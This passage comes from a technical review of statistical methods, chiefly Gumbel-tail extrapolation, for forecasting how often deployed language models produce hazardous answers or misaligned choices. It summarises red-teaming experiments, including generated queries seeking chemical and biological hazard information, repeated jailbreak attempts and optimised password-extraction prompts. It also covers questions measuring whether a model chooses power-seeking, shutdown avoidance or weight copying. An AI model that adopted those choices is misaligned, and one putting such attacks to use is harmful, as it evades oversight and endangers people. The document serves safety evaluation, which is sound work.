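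3. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten highest scores by ordinary least squares.
4. Find the score that one query in *n* exceeds by setting *S* to 1/*n*. This gives *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
5. Convert that score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

With just the two points in the example, the line has *a* = −4.51 and *b* = −15.62. For a deployment of 100,000 queries, log *n* is 11.51, so *Q*(*n*) is −0.91 and the forecast is 8.3%.

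The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has log *n* − *b* where it should have log *n* + *b*. In this example, the printed version would give a very different answer, 99.8%. Schwarzer and Niekum use the correct sign. They also worked out the ranking formula in step 2 from a figure in the original paper, because the text doesn't give it.

The two test probabilities are 10^−5 and 10^−3, so the exponent shrank to 0.6 of its size when the queries became ten times rarer. The forecast multiplies the exponent by 0.6 again for each further tenfold increase in rarity.

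| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 0.016 |
| 100,000 | −1.08 | 0.083 |
| 1 million | −0.648 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | −0.14 | 0.72 |

The ten highest scores are the top 1% of a test of 1,000 queries but the top 10% of a test of 100, which may include fairly ordinary queries. In both cases, the ten points cover only one factor of ten in rarity. To forecast 90,000 queries from 1,000, the developer has to extend the line across almost two more factors of ten.

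The fit also depends on which variable the developer treats as the outcome. Predicting the score from log *S*, instead of log *S* from the score, gives a lower forecast unless the ten points lie exactly on a line. Schwarzer and Niekum see theoretical advantages in this version but didn't test it.

### Three forecasts from one line

The probability from step 5 is the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behaviour frequency, the developer puts the score for the chosen threshold into the line's equation and solves for *S*. In the example, about one query in 140,000 would have an elicitation probability above 10%, and about one in 32 million above 50%.

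The developer has to simulate aggregate risk because it depends on every query in the deployment, not only the worst. For each of the *n* queries, the developer draws a random position in the ranking. If the position is within the range the test covered, the query gets the elicitation probability measured there. If it is in the top 1/*m*, the query gets a value from the extended line. The developer then uses all *n* values to calculate the chance of at least one failure. When forecasting a deployment of 100,000 queries from a test of 1,000, the developer would take about 100 values from the line and the rest from the test.

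### What extreme value theory guarantees

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare, large values. Its central results resemble the central limit theorem, which shows that averages of many different things end up following the same bell curve. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, explain that for most well-known distributions, the values above a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a value exceeds the threshold by more than *x*, given that it exceeds the threshold at all, is about

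(1 + γ*x*/σ)^(−1/γ)

Here σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. If γ is positive, the tail is heavy and very large values are relatively common. If γ is negative, the values have an upper limit. If γ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−*x*/σ), and log *S* falls linearly with *x*. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that γ is zero for the scores.

The theory gives no reason to expect zero in particular. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with training. As developers train language models with more computing power, the logarithm of the average prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power. Taking the highest of more queries is also a kind of search, so they suggest that it might follow a similar pattern. The analogy makes the straight line worth trying but is weak support for relying on it, and they list testing the other shapes as future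 work.

The shape matters a great deal when extrapolating far beyond the test values. The table extends the same two test values to one query in 100,000 using three different shapes.

| Shape of the tail | Forecast |
|---|---|
| γ = −0.2 (scores have an upper limit) | 1.7% |
| γ = 0 (Gumbel-tail method) | 8.3% |
| γ = 0.2 (heavy tail) | 43% |

A developer can't choose between these from ten scores, because the standard error of an estimate of γ from ten values is about 0.3, which is larger than the differences in the table.

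Even when γ is zero, the theory describes the limit as the threshold rises. In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) show that the basic condition justifies extrapolation only to values a bounded number of times rarer than the threshold. Establishing how much further a forecast can go requires another condition, on how fast the tail approaches its limiting shape. In *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, de Valk (2013) describes the basic condition as "of limited value" for forecasts far beyond the data. For tails with γ = 0, long extrapolations, such as from one in 1,000 to one in a million, need a much more restrictive condition that even the normal distribution doesn't meet.

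The normal distribution has γ = 0 in the limit, but its log *S* keeps bending downwards. The top 1% of a normal distribution starts 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 0.1% starts at 3.09. A straight line through those points puts the start of the top 0.001% at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26, so the forecast would be too high. Only about one value in 500,000 reaches 4.62.

None of this helps if the test lacks an entire kind of dangerous query. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the line then describes only the other kinds, so the forecast can be far too low. As Engelke and colleagues put it, there is no information where there are no data, so any guarantee needs extra assumptions. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether those assumptions are good enough for language models.

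### Forecasting hazardous answers

Jones and colleagues treated each of the 19 chemical and biological substances as a separate topic. For each topic, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful write 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of hazardous information. They removed any query that contained the keyword of the answer, since a real attacker wouldn't know it yet. They then calculated the probability that each of four models would produce the topic's chosen sentence: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and their two base models.

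Each forecast used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The baseline method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set and calculates the highest score to expect from *n* draws. It is called the log-normal method because it assumes that −log *p* follows a log-normal distribution. Ordinary queries largely determine its forecast, whereas the Gumbel-tail method ignores them.

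They measured error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The average error was 1.7 for the Gumbel-tail method and 2.4 for the baseline, which means their forecasts were typically off by factors of roughly 50 and 240, respectively. The table averages their results over the nine deployment sizes.

| Evaluation queries | Gumbel-tail error | As a factor | Log-normal error | As a factor |
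|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.02 | 105× | 2.41 | 260× |
| 200 | 1.70 | 50× | 2.40 | 250× |
| 500 | 1.63 | 43× | 2.35 | 220× |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 22× | 2.33 | 210× |

Larger tests greatly improved the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts but barely improved the baseline's. Jones and colleagues suspect this is because the ten highest scores in a larger test are more likely to belong to the true tail.

The 22× error is an average, and individual errors varied widely. The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for tests of 900 queries and deployments of 90,000. Because the average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% of forecasts must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most forecasts were therefore usable as rough guides, but a substantial minority were badly wrong. The errors averaged less than 0.02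 in absolute terms, because the models were very unlikely to produce the exact sentence even for the riskiest queries.

The two methods also erred in different directions. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time and the log-normal forecast 72% of the time, whereas an unbiased method would be too low about half the time. The log-normal method's underestimates also tended to be larger. For a release decision, an overestimate is usually the safer mistake, although it can lead a developer to delay or restrict a harmless model.

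The gap between the methods was much wider for behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues measured the probability of the keyword given the beginning of the answer, and set thresholds for it from 10% to 90%. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic and made a forecast only when fewer than one query in *m* exceeded the threshold, so that a test would usually contain no such query. The Gumbel-tail method was off by a factor of about six on average, and the log-normal method by a factor of about 4,500. Moderately underestimating the risk of the worst queries can lead to an enormous underestimate of how many queries cross a high threshold. Averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the Gumbel-tail method's error.

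For aggregate risk, the average errors with 1,000 evaluation queries were 1.3 and 2.5 powers of ten. The deployments had up to 500,000 queries, but Jones and colleagues sampled them repeatedly from the same 100,000. Larger deployments therefore had more repeats but no new extreme queries, so these results don't test forecasts for queries rarer than one in 100,000.

### How realistic the deployments were

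One model, following one instruction, wrote both the evaluation queries and the deployment queries. The experiments therefore test only extrapolation to a larger number of queries, with the two populations matched as closely as possible. The model's queries are probably also more alike than those of thousands of real attackers, which makes it less likely that the deployment contains a dangerous kind of query missing from the evaluation set.

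The largest deployments gave few independent results. A pool of 100,000 queries is enough for nine separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets with 1,000 and 10,000 queries, but for only one pair when the deployment set has 50,000 or more. The results for 90,000 deployment queries therefore come from one split per topic, and all four models answered the same queries.

Longer extrapolations should be harder, but with 1,000 evaluation queries the average error fell from 1.43 for deployments of 80,000 queries to 1.21 for deployments of 90,000. The other evaluation sizes show a similar drop. One possible explanation is that removing queries with the keyword left some topics with too few for a deployment of 90,000, so the average at that size covers fewer topics than the others.

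In the worst-query tests, no deployment was more than 900 times the size of its evaluation set. The aggregate-risk deployments were up to 5,000 times as large as their evaluation sets, but only because they repeated queries. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line by six factors of ten, while the worst-query tests with 1,000 queries extended it by less than two.

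The forecasts can also modestly improve a developer's choice of how to search for dangerous queries. A developer with a fixed budget who wants to find the most dangerous query can have Claude 3.5 Haiku write many queries or Claude 3.5 Sonnet write fewer, more expensive ones. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when the choice matters more.

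### Forecasting misaligned choices

In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues studied misbehaviour that no attacker had prompted. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They combined these with 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying the model's weights elsewhere. For each question, they forecast the highest probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose the misaligned option under any of the system prompts in deployment.

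The average absolute error was 0.05 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.12 for the log-normal method. Many of these forecasts were easy because some system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned option likely. When no system prompt in the test had pushed the misaligned option's probability above 50%, the Gumbel-tail method had a much smaller advantage, with an error of 0.14 against 0.18. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were too low 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the log-normal method in the smaller tests.

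When Jones and colleagues scored each system prompt on random groups of ten questions, using the mean, the geometric mean and the lowest probability, the Gumbel-tail method no longer had the lower absolute error. Its error was 0.07, compared with 0.06 for the log-normal method. Combining several questions may produce scores closer to a normal distribution, which would make the log-normal method's assumption nearly right.

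### Forecasting from sampled outputs

The experiments so far used exact probabilities for a fixed sentence, word or option, but the most realistic test used repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues counted an output from Claude 3.5 Haiku as a failure if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. They excluded any topic where a query in a first batch of 100 had an elicitation probability above 50%, and made forecasts for deployments of up to 10,000 queries.

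The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. (The main text gives the absolute error as 0.172, but the appendix gives 0.12.) Without extrapolation, using the highest probability in the test as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of about three. These errors aren't comparable with the earlier 1.7, because the riskiest queries here often had probabilities of tens of percent, and a forecast can't be ten times too high when the true value is 50%.

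The cases that matter most to a developer are those where no test query fails more than half the time but some deployment query does. The Gumbel-tail method correctly forecast a probability above 50% in 75% of them. Jones and colleagues don't give the false-alarm rate, which matters because a method that always forecast high values would have caught every case. The average absolute error in these cases was 0.16, compared with 0.57 when the highest probability in the test was used as the forecast, so the method's forecasts were at least close to the actual values.

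### Forecasting from real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts written by real people, taken from WildChat conversations marked as toxic. They calculated the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word from a public list. They tested eleven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast of the highest deployment probability was too low for all eleven, which is more dangerous than a forecast that is too high.

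One of their examples used 250 prompts to forecast the risk from 2,050 others with the smallest Qwen3 model. The forecast was about 60 times too low, although the deployment was only eight times the size of the test. They chose this example to illustrate a large error, so it isn't typical. They fitted the line to the top 50 scores instead of the top ten, because using ten would have made the forecast noisy even if the tail were perfectly straight.

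The likely explanations are that the scores may have a heavier tail than the method assumes, or that deployment may include rare kinds of prompt that the test missed. Both seem more likely for real prompts than for queries that one model wrote from one instruction. The result concerns a single dataset and a mild harm, but it means developers can't count on the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues found.

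### Forecasting new wordings

Angell and colleagues made forecasts without fitting a tail at all. They used their estimates for the 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, 7,725 queries in all. They put a random 30% into an evaluation set and used it to forecast the other 70%. If *F* is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability at or below a threshold τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds τ is

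1 − *F*^*n*

For instance, if one of about 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 5,400 deployment queries will too is about 90%. Angell and colleagues plot the forecasts against the measured results for different thresholds and call the approximation reliable, but they don't give an average error.

The test was easier than it looks, because it split the rewordings at random instead of keeping each request's rewordings together. On average, seven or eight of a request's 25 rewordings would be in the evaluation set. The chance that a request's rewordings would all stay together is about one in 7,500, so it's about 96% likely that every one of the 309 requests had rewordings both inside and outside the evaluation set. The result is good evidence that a developer can forecast the risk from new wordings of requests already tested, but little evidence that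 it can do so for new requests. Testing that would have required putting all the rewordings of about 93 requests in the evaluation set and forecasting the risk from the other 216.

The formula also can't forecast a risk higher than any in the test. If no evaluation query exceeds the threshold, *F* is 1 and the forecast is zero, however large the deployment. The formula is reasonable when the deployment is about twice the size of the test, as it was here, but for a deployment a thousand times larger the developer needs some assumption about the tail. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates of elicitation probability as the input to the Gumbel-tail method. This would at least replace the probability of one fixed sentence with the probability of any harmful answer.

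### Forecasting more attempts at the same requests

An attacker who fails can try again, so a developer may also want to know how many harmful requests would eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests to forecast the share that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. In each attempt, an automated attacker writes a new version of the request, the model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful.

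The simplest forecast takes each request's observed success rate as exact. It then treats every request that failed 100 times as one that will always fail, which makes the result too low. Feng and colleagues instead use the beta distribution described earlier, with parameters α and β. A request with success rate θ survives *N* attempts with probability (1 − θ)^*N*. Averaging this over the beta distribution shows that, for large *N*, the share of requests that survive falls in proportion to *N*^(−α). A developer who knows the share that survived *n* attempts can therefore calculate:

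share surviving *N* attempts ≈ share surviving *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^α

One attack on GPT-4.1-mini randomly changed letters and capitals, and its fitted α was 0.37. With that α, ten times as many attempts should leave 43% as many requests surviving. If 25% of requests survived 100 attempts, about 11% would survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues checked the forecasts against 10,000 real attempts per request, for twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simplest forecast. Most of the remaining errors were underestimates. The beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, and the forecasts stayed fairly accurate in the other three.

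These errors are much smaller than those of the Gumbel-tail method, but the task was also much easier, because the forecast covered the same 159 requests and only ten times as many attempts as the test. When Feng and colleagues fitted the curve to just 40 of the requests, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points, which suggests that the method can work for some unseen requests from the same benchmark. The beta distribution also implies that every request will eventually succeed. Feng and colleagues describe a version that allows for a share of unbreakable requests, but 100 failures aren't enough to tell whether a request is unbreakable or just very difficult.

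The two kinds of forecast depend on opposite ends of the distribution. The value of α reflects how many requests have success rates near zero, since those are the ones that still haven't succeeded after many attempts. Worst-query risk depends on the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A beta distribution could therefore predict the results of repeated attempts very well and still be badly wrong about the most dangerous query in a deployment.

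## Checking how much the forecast depends on the evaluation set

The worked forecast of 8.3% for 100,000 queries came from test results of 0.00001 for the top-1% elicitation probability and 0.001 for the top-0.1% probability. Another 1,000 queries from the same source could easily have given 0.0005 or 0.003 for the top 0.1%. The table shows how the forecast would change. The last column assumes that ten scores lie exactly on the original line and that only the highest moves.

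| Top-0.1% probability in the test | Forecast from two points | Forecast from ten points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.001 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 0.003 | 23% | 19% |

Chance often produces bigger changes than these. The riskiest of 1,000 random queries can be more or less rare than one in 1,000. In 90% of tests, its true rarity is between one in 334 and one in 19,500. On the worked line, those rarities correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.015% and 2.8%. In about 58% of tests, the highest probability would fall outside the table's range.

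The line magnifies such changes because its ten points cover one factor of ten in rarity, and the forecast is two more factors of ten away. If the line were fitted to two points, raising the upper score would raise the forecast score three times as much. With ten points, the other nine reduce this effect, and the forecast score moves about twice as far as the top score. If the developer extends the line from 1,000 queries to a billion, the forecast score moves about five times as far as the top score. Raising the tenth-highest score makes the line flatter, so a riskier tenth query lowers the forecast.

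This magnification applies to scores. In the two-point column, the forecasts differ by about a factor of six, as the test results do, because probabilities have less room to rise as they approach 100%.

### Averaging over many evaluation sets

Jones and colleagues measured how much of their forecast error came from the choice of evaluation set. For each behaviour frequency, they made forecasts from many random evaluation sets, then averaged the forecasts on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the mean error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

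| Behaviour | One evaluation set | Average of many sets |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful keyword | 0.80 (6.3×) | 0.38 (2.4×) |
| Harmful answer, from sampled outputs | 0.76 (5.8×) | 0.52 (3.3×) |
| Misaligned choice | 1.05 (11×) | 0.54 (3.4×) |

Averaging the forecasts cancels errors that differ between evaluation sets. Some sets happen to contain unusually risky queries and give high forecasts, while others give low ones. Averaging doesn't remove errors that push all the forecasts in the same direction, such as those caused by a tail that isn't straight. For the harmful keywords, chance in the choice of queries therefore seems to account for about half of the error.

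The comparison isn't exact. For the log-normal baseline on misaligned choices, averaging the forecasts appeared to raise the error from 4.10 to 5.39. That can't happen within a single set of forecasts, because the error of the average forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts. The two figures were probably calculated with different weights on the questions, and the same could be true of the figures in the table.

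A developer can't improve a real forecast by averaging over many random evaluation sets. A thousand random sets of 1,000 queries would include nearly all of the 100,000 queries that Jones and colleagues generated for each substance. A developer who had tested that many could count how many crossed the threshold.

Testing more queries in a single set helped some forecasts more than others. For the worst-query risk of misaligned choices, going from 100 to 1,000 test prompts cut the average error from 0.070 to 0.044 powers of ten, and the improvement for misuse was even larger. But for the frequency of harmful keywords, the error fell only from 0.84 to 0.76. One reason is that the line still uses just ten points. Another is that Jones and colleagues forecast only behaviours rarer than one query in *m*, so the forecasts from larger sets were for rarer behaviours.

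### The error that a straight tail leaves

Schwarzer and Niekum mathematically split the error in a worst-query forecast into parts due to chance in the highest scores, curvature of the tail, and rare kinds of query that the test missed, plus a remainder. The remainder is small for some tails but can be as large as the chance error when the tail is very heavy or has an upper limit.

The chance error, called the rank term, would exist even if the tail were perfectly straight. The error in raw scores is larger for a model with a steeper tail, meaning that its score rises more each time queries become *e* (about 2.7) times rarer. Dividing the error by that rise gives the same distribution for every model.

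With ten points, this error makes forecasts too high on average. For the highest of 1,000 scores, the method uses an exceedance rate of one query in 1,001, but the true rate, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,780. The method therefore overestimates how common very risky queries are. This overestimate is largest for the top score, so it also makes the line too steep. Fitting log *S* as the outcome, instead of the score, makes the line even steeper.

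The bias grows with the length of the extrapolation. If deployment is ten times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 2.2 times larger than the real one. That factor rises to 4.6 when deployment is 100 times the size of the test, and to 9.6 when it is 1,000 times the size. On the worked line, the highest score among 100,000 queries averages the equivalent of 11%, but the forecast score averages the equivalent of 21%.

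Results from Jones and colleagues fit this pattern. When they used 100 test prompts to forecast misaligned choices, the forecast was too low 27% of the time for deployments of 10,000 prompts and 17% of the time for 90,000. In their red-teaming experiment, forecasts tended to be too high, and more so for longer extrapolations.

A developer can remove most of the bias by changing the formula that assigns a rarity to each score. A formula from hydrology replaces the usual *i*/(*m* + 1) with (*i* − 0.44)/(*m* + 0.12), which places the top score further into the tail. Across 49 combinations of deployment size and number of points, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the usual formula had a bias of up to 3.11 units, while the hydrology formula had a bias of at most 0.42 in either direction.

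They also derived corrections that remove the bias exactly, but these change with the number of points in the fit. If the developer fits the score as the outcome instead, a single set of rarities removes the bias for any number of points, which is the main theoretical advantage of that version.

None of these corrections removes the scatter. For 44 test queries and 891 deployment queries, Schwarzer and Niekum calculate a typical error of 3.2 units, equivalent to misjudging a query's rarity by a factor of about 25. Any forecast of this general kind from the top ten scores has a typical error of at least 2.3 units, or a factor of about ten. Part of that minimum error comes from the deployment queries, so improving the test could not remove that part.

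### The error from a curved tail

A straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as queries become rarer, as they did with the normal distribution in the previous section, and too low if scores rise faster and faster.

The total error can change direction even for one model and one kind of behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum used the offensive-word score from the previous section with a small Qwen3 model and about 121,000 WildChat prompts marked as toxic or flagged in the dataset. They forecast deployments ten times the size of the test. The forecast was too low by 2.5 units on average with 1,000 test prompts, too high by 0.35 with 5,000, and too high by 3.4 with 25,000.

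Part of that last result is probably an artefact, because the researchers drew prompts with replacement from a pool of 121,000. A deployment of 250,000 therefore contained many repeats and no prompt riskier than the riskiest in the pool. But the sign already reverses between 1,000 and 5,000 test prompts, where this problem doesn't arise.

Schwarzer and Niekum also studied other scores, such as the length of a reply and a classifier's rating of a prompt's toxicity. For these two, the forecasts were too high by more than chance error would explain. They suspect the scores approach a ceiling that the test doesn't reach, so the forecast line keeps rising after the real tail has flattened. They tried to confirm this by varying the size of the test, but the results were mixed.

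### A kind of query that the test missed

Suppose one deployment query in 10,000 belongs to a particularly dangerous kind. The chance that a test of 1,000 queries contains none of them is

(1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 90%

Suppose one query in 10,000 is of a particular kind. A deployment of a million queries would contain about 100 of them, but a test of 1,000 queries would contain none about 90% of the time. In those cases, the developer would forecast the deployment's risk from a test without this kind of query. A test of 10,000 queries would still miss it 37% of the time, and the developer would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

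Suppose that these queries have an elicitation probability of 90% and that all the others follow the line in the worked example. Nine tests out of ten forecast a worst-query risk of 22% for a million queries, even though the true figure is at least 90%. In the tenth, a single dangerous query has the top score and pulls the line up so sharply that the forecast is almost 100%. A developer who ran one of the other nine would see no sign of a problem, because the scores fit a straight line perfectly.

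This error, which Schwarzer and Niekum call the occupancy term, can only make a forecast too low, because an extra kind of query can raise the highest probability in deployment but can't lower it.

A similar error occurs if the dangerous kind of query is rarer in the test than in deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two populations of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still have very different worst cases, because those measures give almost no weight to one query in a million. If a developer can show that queries above any high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the population the test was drawn from, they can allow for the difference by making the forecast for a deployment ten times as large. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 8.3% to 22%. The corrected forecast is still not a guaranteed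 upper limit.

The results for the eleven open models in the previous section show that underestimates can outweigh the upward bias from chance. Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 distinct toxic prompts and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random draws. With 44 test prompts, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and by a factor of 246 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The factors for the other nine models fell between these two, and neither model family showed a steady trend with size.

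Those factors overstate the typical error because each comes from the deployment size with the largest underestimate for that model. The forecast was too low at some size for every model, but it may not have been too low at every size. Also, if the line used ten scores, as in most of the paper's experiments, it covered nearly a quarter of the test prompts, which is a very loose definition of a tail.

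### Resampling the queries

The most common way to estimate chance error from a single test is the bootstrap. The developer draws 1,000 queries at random from the 1,000 tested, allowing repeats, and makes a new forecast from them. After many repetitions, the spread of these forecasts indicates how much a forecast would vary between real tests. The method requires no new outputs from the model.

The bootstrap is less reliable for the extreme tail than for an average. A resample can't contain a query riskier than the riskiest one tested, and it leaves that query out 37% of the time. The ten highest scores in a resample usually come from only six or seven different queries.

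Statisticians' results seem to conflict on how much this matters. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) warns that the ordinary bootstrap is not consistent for extreme quantiles, so it can give the wrong spread however large the sample. *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (Litvinova and Silvapulle, 2020) proves that it is valid for high quantiles in large samples, and reports simulations in which it did better than the standard method. The results probably differ because the proof covers methods that use more of the highest values as the sample grows. The Gumbel-tail method always uses ten, so the proof offers little reassurance here.

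A developer can instead simulate the chance error by drawing artificial sets of scores from the fitted tail, making a forecast from each set, and comparing it with the known answer. *Extremal Quantile Regression* describes a related method that generates data from an extreme value distribution. Simulation avoids the problem of repeated queries, but it assumes that the tail has the fitted shape, so it can't reveal curvature in the tail.

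Repeated splits test the shape. With 1,000 queries, the developer could fit the line to a random 100, forecast the highest score among the other 900, and repeat with new splits. Each split can check several deployment sizes, because the second-highest of the 900 scores is roughly the highest score expected from 450 queries.

One split of an evaluation set isn't enough to show how much a forecast depends on that set. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a single split of a set of prompts gave a forecast that was 10.1 powers of ten too low. Across 200 random splits of the same prompts, the typical error was 5.3 powers of ten, and 199 of those splits had a smaller error than the single split.

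The 200 splits aren't independent tests. With 100 queries in one part and 900 in the other, the riskiest query lands among the 900 in 90% of splits, so most splits check the forecast against the same query. The splits also test extrapolation to only nine times as many queries, so they reveal little about a deployment a thousand times larger than the evaluation set.

Random splits also make the check too easy if near-duplicates end up on both sides, as happened with Angell and colleagues' reworded requests. Keeping similar queries on the same side makes the check more realistic, but neither kind of split can reveal a type of query that is missing from the full set of 1,000.

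### Dropping the riskiest query

To check whether the forecast depends on one unusual query, a developer may drop the riskiest query and repeat the forecast. A large fall doesn't show that the top query was a fluke, because the forecast drops sharply even when the scores lie exactly on the worked line. In that case, removing the top query and ranking the rest again lowers the forecast from 8.3% to 2.6%. The query that was second now counts as about one in 1,000 instead of one in 500, and lower-ranked queries shift in the same way, but by less.

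A better version leaves the top query out of the fit but keeps the original ranks of the others. If the scores are on a straight line, the forecast stays at 8.3%. If the forecast changes a lot, the top score is out of line with the rest. The cause could be selection error, which fresh outputs for the query would reveal. The query could also be the set's only example of a dangerous kind of query, in which case deleting it permanently would be a serious mistake.

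Dropping one query also misses problems that several top queries share. If the top ten are all versions of the same prompt, dropping one will barely change the forecast, so the developer should drop the whole family.

Random resampling can't replace this check. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) compared random and targeted removal of votes on leaderboards where people or models vote for the better of two answers. Dropping a random 1% of the votes left the top model unchanged in every trial on nearly all the leaderboards. On the least stable one, Chatbot Arena, the top model kept its place in 77% of trials. But removing 0.00348% of the votes there, chosen for their effect on the ranking, changed which model came first.

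### Changing the number of points

The theory doesn't require ten points, so a developer can also try five, 20 or 50. Using fewer points makes the forecast noisier, while using more may include queries too ordinary to belong to the tail. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) warns that treating a chosen cut-off as certain gives misleading estimates of uncertainty. A developer who tries several cut-offs should therefore report the range of forecasts instead of only the one that looks best.

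A good fit doesn't show which number is right, because a line could pass almost exactly through 50 points and still be inaccurate beyond them. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) points out that a developer has to balance how well a model fits the available data against how well it extrapolates, especially to much higher quantiles.

Schwarzer and Niekum tried up to 500 points on two WildChat scores, with a deployment ten times the size of the test. For reply length, the average error stayed close to what would be expected from chance alone if the tail were straight, and it changed from positive to negative at around 80 points. For the other score, the model's average surprisal per token of a reply, the error rose from 1.1 units with ten points to 6.7 with 500. They attribute the rise to curvature, because a wider range of scores includes more of the bend.

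If the forecast drifts steadily as the developer adds points, the tail is probably curved. A stable forecast is weaker evidence that the tail is straight, because forecasts based on the top 10 and top 20 scores share the ten highest scores and so tend to agree. The tail could also bend beyond the riskiest query tested, where neither forecast has data.

### Leaving out a kind of query

To see how a missing kind of query might affect the forecast, a developer can sort the evaluation queries by kind, fit the line without one kind, and compare the resulting forecast with the highest score among the queries left out.

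Schwarzer and Niekum ran an experiment like this with prompts that try to make a model reveal a password. They tested only the mildest family of prompts, in which no prompt had more than a 0.7% chance of success, and forecast the result for four other families. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. It was typically off by a factor of about 5,200, compared with about 57 when the test and deployment contained the same mix of prompts.

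This check can show that a forecast would have failed without a particular stratum, but only for strata the developer already has. Good results for every known stratum don't show that an unknown one would behave the same way.

The Good–Turing method estimates how much of a population belongs to kinds that a sample lacks. It divides the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by the sample size. If 12 kinds of query appear once each in a test of 1,000, about 1.2% of deployment queries should belong to kinds that the test lacks. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extends the idea to kinds with too few examples to be reliable.

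The result depends on how finely the developer defines a kind. Pal and colleagues sorted motion data from wearable sensors first by activity, and then also by the angle of the sensor and the intensity of movement. When they divided the data very finely, about 95% of use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. Queries to language models have no natural list of kinds to start from, and almost every query is unique if the developer divides them finely enough.

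The estimate is also too imprecise for the rare kinds of query that matter most here. The error bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) puts an estimate from 1,000 samples within about 16 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error of at most one in 10,000 would take about 2.6 billion samples under the same bound. The actual error is often much smaller than the bound, but a low estimate from 1,000 queries still can't rule out the dangerous kind in the earlier example. It also doesn't show whether the unseen queries are dangerous.

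### Training the model to be easier to forecast

A better formula for the line can't make up for kinds of query missing from the evaluation set, because the scores of common queries may contain no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, so that the scores of its riskiest queries fall where the line predicts.

The procedure randomly splits a large set of training queries into a small test set and a large artificial deployment. It fits the usual line to the ten highest test scores and measures how far the line misses the highest deployment scores. It then adjusts the model to reduce the squared error and repeats with new splits. The main version blocks any adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a query's risk score.

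The password experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model instructed never to reveal a secret word. Most prompts were moderately effective attacks, but 0.32% contained text that a search algorithm had optimised to extract the password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and measured the error on seven others.

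Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on average. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 57 before training and about 1.8 afterward. Training the model simply to leak less, or correcting the forecasts with a formula fitted to earlier errors, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six.

In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping on traps, which appeared in only about one layout in 650. The new training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for higher rewards did about as well, with a factor of 15. When the researchers also corrected the forecasts using earlier errors, the factors rose to 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

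Without the block on raising risk scores, the method could make a model more dangerous. In password runs without the block, the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, partly because the model had become worse.

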